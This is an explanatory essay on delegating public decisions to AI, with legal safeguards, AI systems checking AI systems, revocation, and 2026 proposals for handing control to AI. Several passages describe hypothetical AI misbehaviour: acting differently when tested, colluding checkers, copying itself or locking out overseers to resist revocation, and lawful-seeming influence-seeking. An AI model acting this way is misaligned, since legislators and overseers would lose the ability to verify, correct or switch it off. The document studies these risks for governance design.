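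One objection to calling such rule illegitimate is that voters could authorize an AI system to decide for them, just as they authorize members of parliament. One reply is that this assumes someone has already set the agenda, when the people bound by an agenda should set it together. That reply is not quite enough, since parliaments also take up matters that no voter considered at the last election. A better reply may be that members of parliament, unlike an AI system, belong to the public they govern, have to argue with one another in terms that voters can follow, and lose their seats if voters reject what they did.

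Viehoff's argument leaves room for the same limited role. He separates the claim that people must obey experts because they are experts from the claim that experts should fill offices whose authority has some other basis. He rejects the first claim and the strongest argument for the second, but he still allows voters and designers of institutions to take expertise into account. A legislature might then set up a water agency and pick a superintelligence to run it because of the system's skill. Farmers would owe obedience to the office, and the legislature could give the office to someone else.

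Such an agency might handle everyday complaints better than a human one. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* favors indirect democratic oversight of AI, because constant public participation would be burdensome and tiring. It also suggests that people could contest an AI system's decisions more directly and efficiently than a bureaucracy's. A farmer could ask the system at any hour why her share fell and get a full reply, while a government office might take months. This would satisfy Pettit only if someone who does not depend on the system could also accept her objection and overrule the system.

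In *From Chatbots to Policy Makers* (2025), Sung Jun Han, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, sorts AI systems by whether citizens supply the inputs and whether the outputs bind anyone. He gives examples of all four combinations.

| | Output is binding | Output is not binding |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens supply the inputs | "Enlightened preference voting": all citizens give their preferences, background and answers to a test of political knowledge, and a fixed procedure estimates what they would want if fully informed | Chatbots such as ChatGPT |
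| Citizens do not supply the inputs | Multivac, a computer in Asimov's story "Franchise" that decides an election by questioning one representative voter | A fitness tracker, or YouTube's recommendations |

Han plans to argue that AI fits the ideals of self-government, political equality and non-domination only when it gives advice based on citizens' inputs or makes certain limited kinds of binding decisions based on them. The criterion for citizens' input is loose enough that ChatGPT counts as democratic because ordinary people type the questions, although they have no say in how the company trains it.

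Rost reads Han's first question as one about democratic process and places even the limited superintelligence in the binding and undemocratic group, which Han considers the most troubling. As Han words the question, however, the answer depends on the system's inputs. Yudkowsky's plan to have an AI work out what all people would want if they knew more would then move to the same group as enlightened preference voting, because its inputs come from everyone. People would still have no way to correct the result if the AI misread them. Citizens' inputs can make a binding system more democratic than Multivac, but they don't give citizens the control that Pettit requires.

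## Legal rules proposed for delegating public decisions to AI, 2025 and 2026

A legislature that accepts Erman and Furendal's distinction could give an AI system a mandate and keep the choice of aims for itself, but it would have to write that mandate into law. Lawyers who took up this task in 2025 and 2026 mostly started from the rules for government agencies, because agency staff, like such an AI system, know more about their subject than the legislators and judges who supervise them.

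### How legislatures delegate to human agencies

American courts have argued about delegation for more than a century, so the US rules are unusually explicit. Congress creates an agency by statute, states its purpose and lists its powers. The statute must contain an "intelligible principle", an aim definite enough to guide the agency. Courts expect Congress to use explicit words when it grants power over major questions. Before adopting a rule, an agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and explains its choice on a written record. People harmed by the rule can usually sue, and a court can strike it down if the agency ignored important evidence or gave poor reasons. Congress can also repeal the statute, although the president can veto the repeal.

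*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces these rules to railroad regulation. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, when courts and state legislatures could not work out what a fair freight rate was. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could not set future rates because Congress had not expressly given it that power, which Congress then did in 1906. Judges still could not tell whether a particular rate was right, so by 1913 they were checking whether the commission had enough evidence and had followed a fair procedure.

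Caputo calls the underlying problem the "capability-accountability trap". Governments need experts to deal with complex technology, but that expertise makes decisions hard for anyone else to oversee. Checking how decisions are made instead of their substance eases the problem, but creates a growing burden. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency recently needed three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air.

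In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. The president would therefore have more control over an AI system used by such an agency than a few years ago.

### What carries over to AI, and what does not

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, had earlier applied agency law to the narrower question of which decisions about governing AI people could hand to AI systems. Agencies and AI systems raise similar problems because both may have more information than their overseers and may pursue something other than the purpose they were given.

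Caputo draws several lessons from this. People should delegate for specific, limited purposes and keep some decisions for themselves, perhaps including those about the military use of autonomous AI. AI systems should have to give reasons and follow a set procedure, so that overseers have something to check even if they cannot judge the result. The systems should also have to consider comments from the public, who may have information that the system lacks. For instance, an AI system might research how capable a new model must be before its developer has to test it for serious dangers. The system would propose a threshold, and an accountable person would accept or reject it.

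Caputo acknowledges that agency law fits AI poorly in many areas but does not list them. The article on the "fourth settlement" identifies an important one, the requirement that American agencies give their true reasons, not a justification they thought of afterward. An advanced AI system's reasons for a decision, if it has any, lie in patterns of activity inside the model that people cannot yet interpret.

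Giving reasons also takes an AI system less work. A human agency that wanted to invent a justification would need many people to write memos, adjust figures and keep quiet about it. An AI system could write a polished 200-page case for each of ten different water plans in an afternoon. When an AI system can write the record, a persuasive one is much weaker evidence that the agency thought carefully, or honestly, about the decision.

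### Subjects, users, makers and enforcers of law

An AI system in government may also help to write the rules that are supposed to control it. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes AI agents in three legal roles, as subjects of law, users of law, and makers and enforcers of law. Agents are subjects of law in practice because they can do things that would be illegal if a person did them. For example, a start-up's agent that copies data from websites may breach the sites' terms of use, even though the law does not treat the agent as a person. Agents use law when they buy data under a contract or, if courts ever allow it, sue a seller who fails to deliver. They make law when they draft statutes or judicial opinions, and enforce it when they look for tax evasion or issue traffic fines. They may one day choose which laws to enforce and against whom.

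Combining these roles creates a conflict of interest. An agent that trades in cryptocurrency could draft loose rules for cryptocurrency. Kolt points to a milder, existing case in which several of Anthropic's Claude models helped write the "constitution" that guides Claude's behavior. Anthropic's staff invited the models to help and kept control of the document. But if a legislature used a similar model to draft the statute governing its water system, it would need to ask who chose the wording of the limits.

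Separate institutions may also not judge independently if their AI agents use the same model and make the same mistakes. A few companies make the strongest models, so the agent that drafts a law and the agent that helps a judge interpret it may share one. Kolt calls the result a "legal monoculture".

Even well-meant rules could stop working as law if an AI system changed them faster than people could learn them, explained them in terms people could not follow, or demanded precautions no person could take. A water rule that changed every hour for each farm might divide the river very efficiently, but a farmer could not plan a crop around it. Kolt argues that such rules would amount to arbitrary power, because law has to be general and public.

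### Officials who can refuse an order

Human officials also limit power by refusing unlawful orders. American soldiers have a duty to disobey some of these orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse, although its extent is unclear. Officials who obey may face prosecution. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments could lose this protection if AI agents replace their staff. It uses "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to whoever it serves and obeys the law only when breaking it might get that person into trouble. The threat of prison would not deter such an agent, and a head of state with enough of them would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials.

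If an unlawful order needs 20 officials to carry it out, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is about 88 percent. One refusal may not stop the order, but it gives a court or a journalist a witness. If 20 copies of one AI model with the same 10 percent chance of refusing do the work instead, and they all respond alike, the chance of any refusal falls to 10 percent. A model that reliably refused unlawful orders would protect people better than the 20 officials, so the protection depends heavily on how developers train the model.

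O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", meaning agents designed to refuse illegal actions, even on orders from the people they work for. Governments would have to keep agents without this design out of powerful posts, much as they keep many people with criminal convictions out of the police and the army. Earlier scholars expected engineers to translate each legal rule into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read statutes and court decisions and reason about them with some reliability.

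A prison example shows how delegating public decisions to AI can leave an injured person without compensation. A warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. Under American law the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner cannot sue it, because it is not a legal person. The nurses are not liable because the system deceived them, and in states where the government itself is immune, the prisoner receives nothing. A legislature could fix part of this without any advance in AI by making the state liable for what its systems do, though money would not restore the prisoner's sight.

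The proposal depends on solving at least part of the alignment problem. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot yet guarantee that an agent will follow the law, even when they try. Law-following AI also offers little protection against bad laws. A ruler who controls the legislature can legalize an abuse before ordering it, though a human official may still refuse out of conscience. If the agent must accept the government lawyers' interpretation of the law, the ruler may need only a favorable legal opinion. An agent that gave more weight to independent courts would be harder to misuse.

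O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that governments would be wise to avoid these problems by keeping AI agents out of public posts, though they do not rule it out. A government that did so would give up better public services, and it might need trusted AI systems to supervise private ones. It might also feel forced to use AI agents if less hesitant foreign rivals did. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to develop the idea of law-following AI further, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

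### A state that becomes too strong or too weak

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) take foreign rivals and private systems more seriously than most lawyers do. They build on the "narrow corridor", the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that people are free only while the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. AGI could upset this balance in either direction, leaving the state too weak to keep order or society too weak to restrain it.

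One risk is that the state becomes too strong because surveillance becomes cheap. Many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them loosely. Drivers often roll through stop signs at empty junctions, and Tesla's driving software learned to do the same from them. In 2022, American regulators had Tesla recall the software for this reason. If cameras and AI enforced the stop-sign rule as strictly against human drivers, the same law would be much harsher to live under. Kolt adds that perfect enforcement could end civil disobedience and mean that people are punished before they can challenge an unjust law in court.

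In the opposite case, the state becomes too weak because private groups use AI better than it does. They could hide money in complicated financial structures or overwhelm regulators with the activity of billions of agents. If farm companies' agents traded water through hundreds of shell firms in a morning, a water board without AI would keep its legal powers but could no longer tell who was using the river.

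Bullock and colleagues argue that once AI systems do most government tasks better and more cheaply than people, governing well would practically require automation. This argument omits the value of having officials who can refuse an order or answer to a court, though they treat accountability as a serious problem elsewhere. They recommend technical safeguards, institutions that combine AI with human oversight, and tools that protect privacy. The two dangers they describe make a law on delegation harder to write, because a limit that protects farmers from the water board may also help the largest farms evade the board.

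### A sample delegation for the river basin

In the third arrangement of the drought example, a statute makes the system's water shares binding, and people hear appeals. The sample act below applies the lawyers' proposals to that case in six clauses. Each clause would work fairly well for a system about as capable as the people who check it. If the system were far more capable than they are, some clauses would weaken much more than others.

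> **Scope.** Each year the system divides the basin's water among existing users. It must first supply drinking water and the minimum flow for fish, then minimize the total loss to farms. It may not cut any farm below half its ordinary share. If there is too little water for that, the water board decides.

The aims supply the intelligible principle, and the minimum share guards against reading them too literally. Suppose the farms must give up 25 of their 60 units of water. Grain farms normally use 25 units and lose 1 million dollars for each unit they give up, while orchards use 35 and lose 3 million per unit. Without a minimum share, taking all the grain farms' water produces the smallest total loss.

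A legislator could foresee that problem, but a far more capable system might find many divisions that fit the words and that nobody thought to exclude. This capability gap matters more when the aims leave more discretion. The minimum share would be much less affected by the gap, because anyone with a water meter can check it. In a year with only 60 units for the whole basin, the city's 25 and the river's 10 would leave 25 for the farms. That is less than half of the 60 the farms ordinarily get, so the decision would return to people.

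> **Forbidden actions.** The system may not change anyone's right to water, acquire money or property, alter its own instructions, or lobby officials about its powers. It must refuse any order that would break the law.

If the gap is large, people might not notice a violation. Kolt warns that a superintelligent agent could avoid open violations while committing hidden ones, and that current agents often recognize when someone is testing them and behave differently. The system might also reach a forbidden result by lawful means. For example, it could obey the ban on lobbying but publish forecasts so alarming that farmers ask the legislature to widen the system's powers.

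Harm can also build up from individually harmless actions. Kolt, Caputo and others make this point in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), where they question whether laws written for people suit systems with superhuman speed and scale. For example, a system that adjusted thousands of canal gates every minute might dry out a wetland without ever breaking a rule.

The ban is more reliable if engineers also remove the means of breaking it, for example by giving the system no bank account. Technical limits also need a legal counterpart. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that existing software can confirm that an agent had permission to use a database, but not which law authorized its action or who is responsible for it. They propose a register that ties each agent to a responsible person or organization, along with legal limits that software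 checks each time the agent acts. These checks would stop an agent from exceeding the written limits, but not from doing harm within them.

> **Reasons.** With each share, the system publishes its data, its method and the actual reasons for the number. The board keeps a public file on the system's purpose, tests, known faults and versions. It gives notice before using a new version that noticeably changes the shares in a standard set of test years.

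The file follows Caputo's proposal for a "Model and System Dossier", which would become part of the record that courts review. The notice follows the proposal for a "material-model-change trigger". A software update can change who gets water as much as an amendment to the law can, so the public should hear about the update beforehand.

A court could find no fault in the published reasons without knowing whether they were the real ones, and a wider gap would make this harder to find out. Caputo hopes that research will eventually let people confirm what a system relied on, which nobody can do with a human official, but calls this more speculative. Some tests work without anyone following the system's reasoning. An auditor can change only the owner's name in a farm's record and see whether the share changes, or run the last twenty droughts through the old and new versions and compare the results.

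> **Appeal.** A farmer may appeal to a panel of three people. The panel may examine the system, hear new evidence and set a different share. The state pays compensation for an unlawful cut as if an official had ordered it.

European law on human review would probably require something similar. The last sentence fixes the flaw in the prison example. Even with a large gap, the panel could correct mistakes of fact, such as a broken meter or a well the system did not know about. It would find it much harder to judge a claim that the method itself was unfair, because the system could answer every argument better than the farmer's lawyer could make it.

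Appeals could also take too long. If the system sends notices to 20,000 farms and 5 percent of them appeal, a panel that hears five cases a day needs 200 working days, and the crops will have died by then. The legislature could appoint more panels, or postpone any cut that would kill an orchard until someone has heard the appeal. Panels that used AI to work faster would need a different model from the one that set the shares.

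> **Expiry.** The system's authority ends after three years unless the legislature renews it.

An expiry date works despite a capability gap because it requires no technical understanding. It also prevents an executive who likes the system from keeping it by vetoing a repeal, because the authority ends if nobody acts. The gap matters when legislators decide whether to renew the authority, because they would have to judge how people would have fared without the system, a difficulty Rost describes. They could get an independent comparison by having people manage one part of the basin throughout the three years.

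> **Revocation.** The legislature may end the system's authority at any time, and the water board may suspend it for 60 days. During a suspension, every farm takes the same percentage cut. The supplier must hand over all data and records in a form that other software can use.

The clause works only if the system is also corrigible, which is one of Rost's six tests, and a statute cannot guarantee that. If the system could copy itself elsewhere or lock the board out of the canal controls, a vote to end its authority would change only its legal status. Physical controls, such as gates that staff can close by hand, would help against a system of moderate ability, but nobody can be sure they would be enough against a superintelligence.

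### AI systems that check other AI systems

Most of these clauses assume that someone can find out what the system is doing. When people no longer can, the usual proposal is to have another AI system check it. Developers already use AI to test AI, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect trusted systems to become the main way of supervising untrusted ones. Caputo's proposed test for the courts, "deference to audit", could also lead to AI checking AI. Judges would ask whether an agency had audited its system to a recognized standard, rather than whether its decision was right, and auditors would need AI to examine a system far more capable than themselves.

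A checking system could restore human review where it finds faults that people can confirm. For example, it might search a million records and report that the allocating system counted one reservoir twice. An engineer could confirm the mistake in ten minutes, even if no engineer could have found it. People could verify such a report without trusting the checker, but they would still have to trust it when it reported no faults.

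Judgments about fairness are different, because if the checker reports that the shares treat grain farmers unjustly and the allocating system disagrees, people face the same question as before, with two expert opinions instead of one. The legislature could decide in advance how to handle such disagreements, for example by keeping last year's shares until a panel has ruled. No one would then have to work out immediately which system was right, but the checker could block any change by objecting, which would give it some governing power.

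Adding more checkers helps only if they miss different errors. Suppose the allocating system makes 100 serious errors and a checker misses 20 of them. A second checker that errs independently would miss a fifth of those, leaving 4. But if 15 of the 20 come from a weakness in a model that both checkers use, the second checker would miss those too, leaving about 15 undetected. Bullock and colleagues raise the same concern about a model that many agencies share, since one fault could produce bad decisions in all of them at once. A government could buy its checkers from different companies, but that might not be enough if the companies train their models on similar data.

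People can measure a checker's skill by planting errors and counting how many it finds, but this works less well if the checker can recognize a test. Two capable systems might also cooperate against the people who set one to watch the other. Checking AI with AI therefore means that people must decide whether to trust the checker instead of whether to trust a very capable allocating system. That is progress if the checker is simpler, has a narrower task or reports faults that people can confirm. If the checker has to be as capable as the system it checks and people must take its word, trusting it is no easier than trusting that system.

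### Revocation when nobody else can do the work

The power to revoke is the last safeguard, and it can lose its value even if the system doesn't resist. Suppose 40 employees each handled 500 farms before the system took over. Twelve years later, four of them remain, and they can handle 2,000 of the 20,000 farms. The legislature can still end the system's authority by a majority vote, but that would leave 18,000 farms with no one to set their share. Legislators who know this will tolerate a lot before voting to do so, so the supplier has little reason to fear them.

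The American government is cutting its expert staff while it adopts AI. Its agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 with a high impact on people, according to Caputo. Caputo warns that the companies that build and maintain these systems could gain power over the agencies that depend on them. To prevent this, an agency could insist on the right to audit systems and move its data to another supplier, employ its own evaluators, and build the most important systems itself.

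These measures protect an agency against dependence on one supplier, but an agency that can switch suppliers may still be unable to do without AI. The equal percentage cut in the sample act is meant for that situation. A clerk could calculate it with a spreadsheet, much as California's water board used one in 2021 and 2022. The cut does not have to match the AI system's results, as long as water users in the basin can tolerate it for a season.

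In the example of the grain farms and orchards, the system with the minimum share in place would take 12.5 units from each group, and the farms would lose 50 million dollars in total. An equal percentage cut would take about 10.4 units from the grain farms and 14.6 from the orchards, and the total loss would be about 54 million. Switching the system off for a year would therefore cost about 4 million dollars, which a legislature could reasonably pay to stop a system it no longer trusted. The legislature could test that estimate by occasionally using the equal percentage cut in an ordinary year.

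The cost of a year without the system would rise as the system improved. If a far more capable system cut the farms' losses to 10 million dollars, a year without it would cost 44 million. Farms might also take on debt or plant crops that need more water, expecting the system to keep running, and some would then go bankrupt under the simple rule. The legislature could limit this dependence by requiring farms to keep enough savings or stored water to survive a season of equal cuts. Farms would lose part of the system's benefit every year, but the vote to revoke would remain a realistic option.

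## Designs for a handover of control, July to October 2026

The sample act for the river basin lets people take the power back, because the system's authority lapses after three years and a clerk with a spreadsheet can stand in for it. Two designs from 2026 go much further and involve a handover (some writers call it a handoff), which is a deliberate transfer of control over society's direction to AI systems. In July the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, recommended a plan that ends with AI systems in control of the world. In October the essayist Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, described five forms that rule by AI could take.

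### A treaty to delay superintelligence

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues. They had predicted in *AI 2027* that the race between AI companies would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new scenario describes what they want to happen instead. They recommend the plan but don't expect governments to adopt it. The later events in the story are their predictions of what would follow if governments did.

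In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explained that under the story's rules, America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when they have a reason to. He presented the plan as a minimum standard for other proposals. A politician who wants to ban data centers, for instance, should be able to say where the ban eventually leads and whether that is as good as Plan A.

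In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They prohibit rapid intelligence explosions, in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up. Companies have to publish their research, so governments can see what is happening and enforce limits. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The two countries also deliberately adopt "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence with computing power as the target. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

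One reader objected that open research could undermine the treaty, because controls on large data centers would no longer help if someone published a learning method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Another reader answered that the plan also tries to slow progress in methods. The AI Futures Project replied that banning researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to assess the risks of AI and the evidence that a system is safe. Outsiders would especially need that evidence before a handover, because without it they would have to take the developers' word that the systems deserved power.

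The authors chose delay over prohibition, though not with great confidence. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported their view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready. In the online discussion, however, they called Plan S, which would shut down AI development, a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz later took a firmer position in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), arguing that not building superintelligent AI is the only known plan that avoids a handover without being at least as "doomed or cursed" as a handover.

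### What changes hands in 2040

In the scenario's last steps, AI alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI systems in 2039, and they pass "the torch" to the systems in 2040. This gives the systems control of the world, a far broader mandate than managing a river or policing a treaty. The order of the steps implies that before the handover, researchers must understand alignment well enough to call it a science, and people must then have some experience of trusting the systems.

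Dozens of companies in several countries would have strong models and published research, so there would be many candidates for power. This is a better starting point than the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where a single committee controls the only aligned superintelligence. But somebody would have to choose among the candidates. If a Chinese and an American model both passed every test but disagreed about how to divide a river that crosses a border, choosing between them would settle the dispute in advance.

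The scenario puts the handover and the arrival of superintelligence in the same year, and their order also matters. If people hand control to systems only slightly more able than themselves, human experts can still check much of the systems' work, but those systems might then decide how to build their far more capable successors. If people wait until superintelligence exists, they must judge it directly, with all the difficulties Rost describes.

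Consent is harder to arrange than the scenario's dates suggest. A country that elects its parliament every five years might hold no national election between the announcement that alignment is a science and the transfer of control. A coordinated handover also seems to require regulators to cooperate across borders, and they could hardly wait for voters in every country. Any country that wanted to keep human government would need a way to opt out, which would be difficult if the transfer covered the whole world.

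People would keep a great deal of wealth. In the economic model published with the scenario, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months. A "Citizen's Dividend" spreads the gains, so the average person's real wealth also grows about 200-fold. Someone with 30,000 dollars in 2030 would have about 6 million in 2040. Kulveit and colleagues would still call people's position relative disempowerment if they no longer made the important decisions.

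Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast about the plan, write that the decade before 2040 is for solving alignment, spreading power widely and keeping everything reversible. Governments could reverse the treaty by letting companies build faster again. People could reverse a handover only if the systems in control cooperated or were weak enough to overpower. Aligned systems might well cooperate, but people would most need to reverse the handover if alignment had failed, which is also when it would be hardest to do.

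### Objections to the date and the speed

The AI Futures Project paid a consultant to criticize drafts of the scenario, and asked for the unresolved criticisms to appear at its launch. The consultant first objected that it was unclear whether the authors want a handover in 2040. The scenario might describe the best future they can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the easiest to persuade people to aim for. The consultant also wanted a far slower handover because, even if experts became confident in AI systems by 2040, most people would not have had time to understand the change and agree to it.

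The paper recommends adopting the plan and predicts its effects, but that distinction does not quite settle the question, because the handover is both an effect of the plan and a new decision that people would have to make. One reader replied that the paper does explain the timing, in a supplement about how fast AI abilities are expected to grow. Such a forecast can explain why the systems might be ready in 2040, but it cannot show that voters would be ready to hand over control.

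The consultant had advised removing every date after the treaty, because the right pace would depend on alignment research and on what citizens vote for. With "2040" in the title, many people will take away only that the authors want AI in charge by then. The consultant also doubted that anybody, even people who want AI to advance quickly, wants the "five centuries in five years" of scientific progress that the scenario describes. Presenting such a fast transition as the optimistic case might make slower and more democratic ones look politically impossible.

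The second objection was about China. The consultant expected AI to disrupt politics in both the United States and China well before superintelligence. American parties would fear each other's use of it, and Chinese leaders would worry about losing control of their population. Both governments might then slow down for domestic reasons. A treaty would be sturdier if it rested on laws that each country already wanted. One imposed from the top could help leaders concentrate power at home, and the same few people might then also decide the terms of a handover.

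The consultant's third objection was that the scenario too readily assumes a sudden jump in AI abilities. Test scores have risen much faster than AI's effects on the world, and the scenario does not explain why this gap should close. The consultant guessed that in 10 to 20 years control over AI would matter about as much as control over the American or Chinese military does today. That would be very fast by historical standards, but slower than the change in the scenario.

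Kokotajlo expressed some sympathy for the criticisms but rejected the charge of being uncritical. He pointed to his record of forecasts since 2021. He had overestimated AI's effect on persuasion, but AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted. He also argued that using AI to speed up AI research is a real-world effect, probably the most important kind, and that it was happening faster than almost everyone had expected. This is a good answer on the speed of research, but it does not address the first objection, because faster research would leave citizens even less time to consent.

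Another reader asked why the American government never takes over the AI companies in the story, although it would have the legal power and strong political reasons to do so. If it did, the systems that received power would belong to a government rather than to competing firms. In *Plan A*, published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) acknowledged "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy. He wanted other writers to work out competing plans in the same detail, since a plan described only in general terms may contain contradictions that nobody has noticed.

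### Alexander's five forms of AI rule

Alexander's *Against Against Handover* (October 2026) separates two ideas that critics tend to confuse, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Successionism holds that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even if this harms human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes it. Handoverism holds that people should keep putting their own interests first, but that giving control to aligned AI systems might serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

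Parekh lists Alexander's five forms in order, starting with the one closest to today's human control: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". Parekh describes only the last. The descriptions of the other four here are based on the familiar political arrangements their names refer to, so Alexander's own versions may differ.

Kemalism takes its name from Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic in 1923. The Turkish army long saw itself as the guardian of his secular order. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 and later returned power to civilians both times. A Kemalist AI would presumably leave ordinary government to people and step in only to protect the constitution. For example, a water board could divide the river's water as it liked, but if its chair canceled the board's elections to stay in office, the AI would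 remove the chair and call a vote.

People might keep the right to amend the constitution that such an AI guards, but they could not have an easy way to dismiss the AI, because anyone planning to overthrow the constitution would do that first. The AI would also decide for itself when a crisis was serious enough to act. Turkey's generals interpreted similar discretion broadly. After the 1980 coup, they dissolved the existing political parties, and the 1982 constitution preserved the army's influence over civilian governments.

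"President Claude" refers to Anthropic's AI model. A president carries out laws that other people make, so this AI would decide how to run the agencies, whom to appoint and how to respond to a flood. People would keep the legislature and the courts, so citizens of the river basin would still decide through their legislators whether orchards matter more than fish. People could also refuse to re-elect the AI or remove it for misconduct, which on paper makes this the easiest of the five forms to withdraw.

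The company that trains an AI president's model could change the president's judgment mid-term, without an election, by updating the model. This problem has no close parallel among human presidents. Caputo's proposed notice of important changes to a model would help voters, but they would also need the power to keep the old version.

A "Parliament of Angels" suggests many benevolent AI systems that debate and vote. By making the laws, they would set society's aims, and Erman and Furendal think only citizens and their representatives may do that. How much people still decided would depend on who chose the members. If each district instructed its own AI delegate, voters could replace a bad one without abolishing the parliament, but people would have nothing left to decide if the members chose their own successors.

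Debate among the members, like checks between AI systems, would protect people against a misaligned member only if the members did not all share the same flaws.

"Night-watchman state" is an old name for a government that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI of this kind would decide matters of security and leave everything else to people. Farmers and the city could bargain over the river however they liked, but the AI would stop anyone who tried to blow up the dam. Tegmark's gatekeeper has an even smaller task. Yudkowsky's Sysop protects people in a similar way but also distributes matter and computing power.

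The Night Watchman has a much narrower remit than a parliament but comes later in the list, possibly because it would be harder to remove. To keep the peace, it would have to be stronger than any army or rival AI system, and people could not be free to dismiss it, since an aggressor might win the vote. People would still make nearly all everyday decisions, but they would give up, perhaps permanently, the power to remove the watchman.

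*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* uses the same name for a separate proposal (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Its author works on aligning AI and wrote it after a week at the research group Forethought on what to do with AI once people can align it. K. Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered a very similar idea in 2022. This watchman is meant as a first step, which raises the question of who could end its role.

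In the strongest form, "God", people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit, after which no further human decisions are needed. Bostrom's sovereign has a mandate, such as keeping a river basin healthy, but this system would also choose its own goals. A benevolent one might decide that people should govern themselves and give most of the power back. But people could not force it to, and if they later asked for the power back, they would get it only if the AI agreed.

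### Handovers without an AI ruler

Control could also pass to AI systems without any new ruler, if developers let the systems decide how to develop AI. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes this as a main strategy for handling the risks of AI. The AI systems would do virtually all the work of building more capable and aligned successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions. As systems improve, a developer that keeps making every decision itself falls behind, and beyond some level of ability, people can no longer control them. No law would have to change, and the public might not learn of the decision to defer until the successors existed.

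Redwood Research thinks developers should defer only to systems slightly more capable than the work requires. Such systems are probably easier for people to test than the strongest ones available, and less able to hide flaws. This advice is hard to follow in a race, because a developer with a much stronger model would have to leave it unused.

Forethought has published a proposal to hand over control to "philosophically reflective" AI systems, arguing that they would be less likely to make terrible moral mistakes. One way to do this would be to give AI systems basic political rights. If those rights included an equal vote, they would raise the problem of copied voters that Bostrom and colleagues described, and outnumbered human voters could not reverse the change at the next election. A legislature could reduce this danger by giving all AI systems together a fixed share of the seats.

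### Knowing that a system is aligned before giving it power

All of these designs require people to know that a system is aligned before they give it power, and to be more certain of this when they cannot take the power back. If President Claude favored the city over the farms, voters could correct the mistake at the next election, provided the system accepted the result, but the same flaw in "God" might be permanent.

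Good behavior in tests is the most obvious evidence that a system is aligned, but its value depends on how a misaligned system would behave in them. Suppose a new system has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. An aligned system always passes a certain test, and a misaligned one passes 5 percent of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 1 in 180. But if a misaligned system can recognize the test and behave well until it is over, it always passes too, and the chance remains 10 percent no matter how many such tests are run.

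Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could provide evidence that does not depend on the system's behavior. If a tool found 80 percent of misaligned systems and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would reduce a 10 percent chance of misalignment to about 2 percent. A government might accept that risk for a system it could switch off, but it would be reckless to accept it for a system that would rule permanently.

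The good conduct that alignment training produces must also generalize to situations unlike those in training, and a handover would be an extreme case. Developers can ask a model what it would do in imaginary worlds, but no model has ever controlled an army or a national budget, so nobody can observe how one behaves when people cannot stop it. People could first give a system real power over one river basin. Such a trial would reveal honest mistakes, but probably not the kind of influence-seeking that Paul Christiano described.

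Some readers of *AI 2040* wanted to use the years of delay to raise human intelligence, partly because more intelligent people might do better at alignment. *AI 2040* responded that this was less important than its supporters thought, since enhanced people might also build superintelligence faster. It projected that raising the intelligence of most of the population would take at least two generations. It also mentioned other ways to prepare, such as open-source lie detectors and monitoring that protects privacy. A lie detector that worked on AI systems would help a great deal with verification, if researchers could confirm that it worked on systems more capable than those they had tested.

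### The evidence in late 2026

Anthropic has reported mixed results on generalization. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehavior in a test with fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits.

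The last result matters most for a handover because a developer who looked only at the test would have concluded that both kinds of training worked. The audits exposed the difference, but audits of a system about to receive power over a whole society would need to cover situations that nobody has experienced. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

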